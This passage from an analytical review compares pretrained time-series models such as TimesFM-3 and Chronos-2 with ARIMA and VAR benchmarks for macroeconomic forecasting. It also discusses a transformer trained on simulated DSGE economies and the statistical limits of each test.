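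The first row of the table shows that pretraining can help on short records even when the process is linear. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave the ARIMA model the true lag orders, its error with 24 observations fell from 1.485 to 1.351, below the 1.417 of TimesFM-3. Across the processes that an ARIMA model describes exactly, ARIMA with known orders beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 cases. The pretrained model therefore had an advantage on these series because it avoided a bad choice of lag order. A Bayesian VAR avoids the same choice through shrinkage.

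TimesFM-3 was also the most dependable model. Its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for the same process and length, while automatic ARIMA's reached 2.22 times. ARIMA did worst on seasonal series with only two years of data, where it always chose a non-seasonal model. Excluding those series, its worst ratio was 1.62. The four other pretrained models had worst ratios between 2.18 and 3.06, so pretraining does not generally make a model dependable.

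It did not last at long horizons either. In a separate test of 48-step forecasts, one process had levelled off near 200 before the forecasts began. TimesFM-3 predicted that it would fall to 128 on average, and the other two pretrained models tested also predicted a decline.

Ebrahim and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, using only the last part of each record. With 24 observations, TimesFM-3 had an error of 1.046, compared with 1.096 for an average of three classical methods and 1.175 for automatic ARIMA. With 48 observations, the classical average was level with TimesFM-3 (0.955 against 0.961). This pattern matches the simulations, although the pretrained models may have trained on some of these series. Most US macroeconomic series are far longer than 48 months, so TimesFM-3's advantage matters more for new series and for countries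 with short records.

### US data from after training

The same study tested the models on macroeconomic data too recent to be in the documented training data of TimesFM-3. The models received 240 months of 101 FRED-MD series, ending in December 2024, and forecast the next 18 months. The table gives the mean error on the same scale as before.

| Model | January 2025 to June 2026 | November 2025 to June 2026 |
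|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.540 | 0.722 |
| TiRex | 0.556 | 0.746 |
| Average of three classical methods | 0.556 | 0.756 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.593 | 0.808 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 | 0.857 |
| Value from a year earlier | 0.896 | 1.145 |

TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate than repeating the value from a year earlier, but its differences from the other classical methods were not significant. Its mean error was high because of a few series where it continued a recent movement too far, such as the interest rate cuts of 2024. The median errors of TimesFM-3 and automatic ARIMA were close, at 0.426 and 0.411.

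This test provides less information than 101 independent series would. All the forecasts start from the same month, so one unexpected event can affect many of them. If the differences in error between two models have an average correlation of 0.1 across series, the 101 series provide about as much information as nine independent ones. The inputs also come from the August 2026 vintage and include revisions that forecasters did not have in December 2024, although every model had this advantage.

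The more important limit for choosing between VARs and networks is that every model forecast each series only from its own past. The study included no VAR and ran TimesFM-3 without the multivariate abilities that distinguish it from earlier versions. Pretraining gave no clear advantage over good univariate methods in these 18 months, but the study did not test which model makes better use of the links between series.

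### Training on a simulated economy

The agent-based study described earlier trained a network on simulated economies but never tested it on a real one. In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, Chib, Tan and Zhang (2026) did both. They trained their network on simulations from a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which derives the movements of the whole economy from the decisions of households, firms and a central bank. They estimated the model on 50 quarters of US data, from 1947 to 1959, and used it to simulate 10,000 histories of 1,000 quarters. The simulations included changing volatility and occasional extreme shocks.

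Chib and colleagues then trained small transformers on a mixture of 90 per cent simulated and 10 per cent real data, with the real data covering 231 quarters from 1960 to 2017. If quarters were sampled evenly within each part, each real quarter appeared about 4,800 times as often as each simulated one. They chose this mixture over ordinary fine-tuning because they expected that a few hundred real quarters would barely change a network already trained on ten million simulated ones. Guerron-Quintana and colleagues had the opposite problem with Chronos-2, which overfitted its short sample. How much fine-tuning changes a network depends on the number and size of the training steps as well as on the amount of data.

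For each of seven variables, including output growth, inflation and the interest rate, the network gives a probability for each of ten ranges rather than an exact value. On 31 quarters from late 2017 to mid-2025, it picked the correct range at least as often as a regularly re-estimated VAR for all seven variables, and for most of them it also gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than the VAR did. Reducing the share of simulated data made the forecasts worse overall.

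Using ranges keeps the pandemic from dominating the scores, since a record fall counts as one outcome in the lowest range, whatever its size. But the test covers only 31 quarters. If a model picks the right range 40 per cent of the time, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, even without autocorrelation.

The gains may again come from better estimation. The DSGE model's equations are linear approximations, so for given parameters the expected path of the simulated economy is a linear function of its current state. From the simulated data, which make up nine tenths of the training set, the network therefore learns mainly which linear relationships are plausible and how volatility changes. The benchmark, a conventional VAR, lacked this information. If it had four lags and no shrinkage, each equation had 28 lag coefficients, and with 231 quarters of data, estimation error would add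 about 14 per cent of the noise variance.

In 2004, Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide gave a Bayesian VAR the same kind of help by using a DSGE model to form its prior. If the transformer also beat a VAR of that kind, with similar allowance for changing volatility, that would be much stronger evidence that the transformer's nonlinearity is useful.
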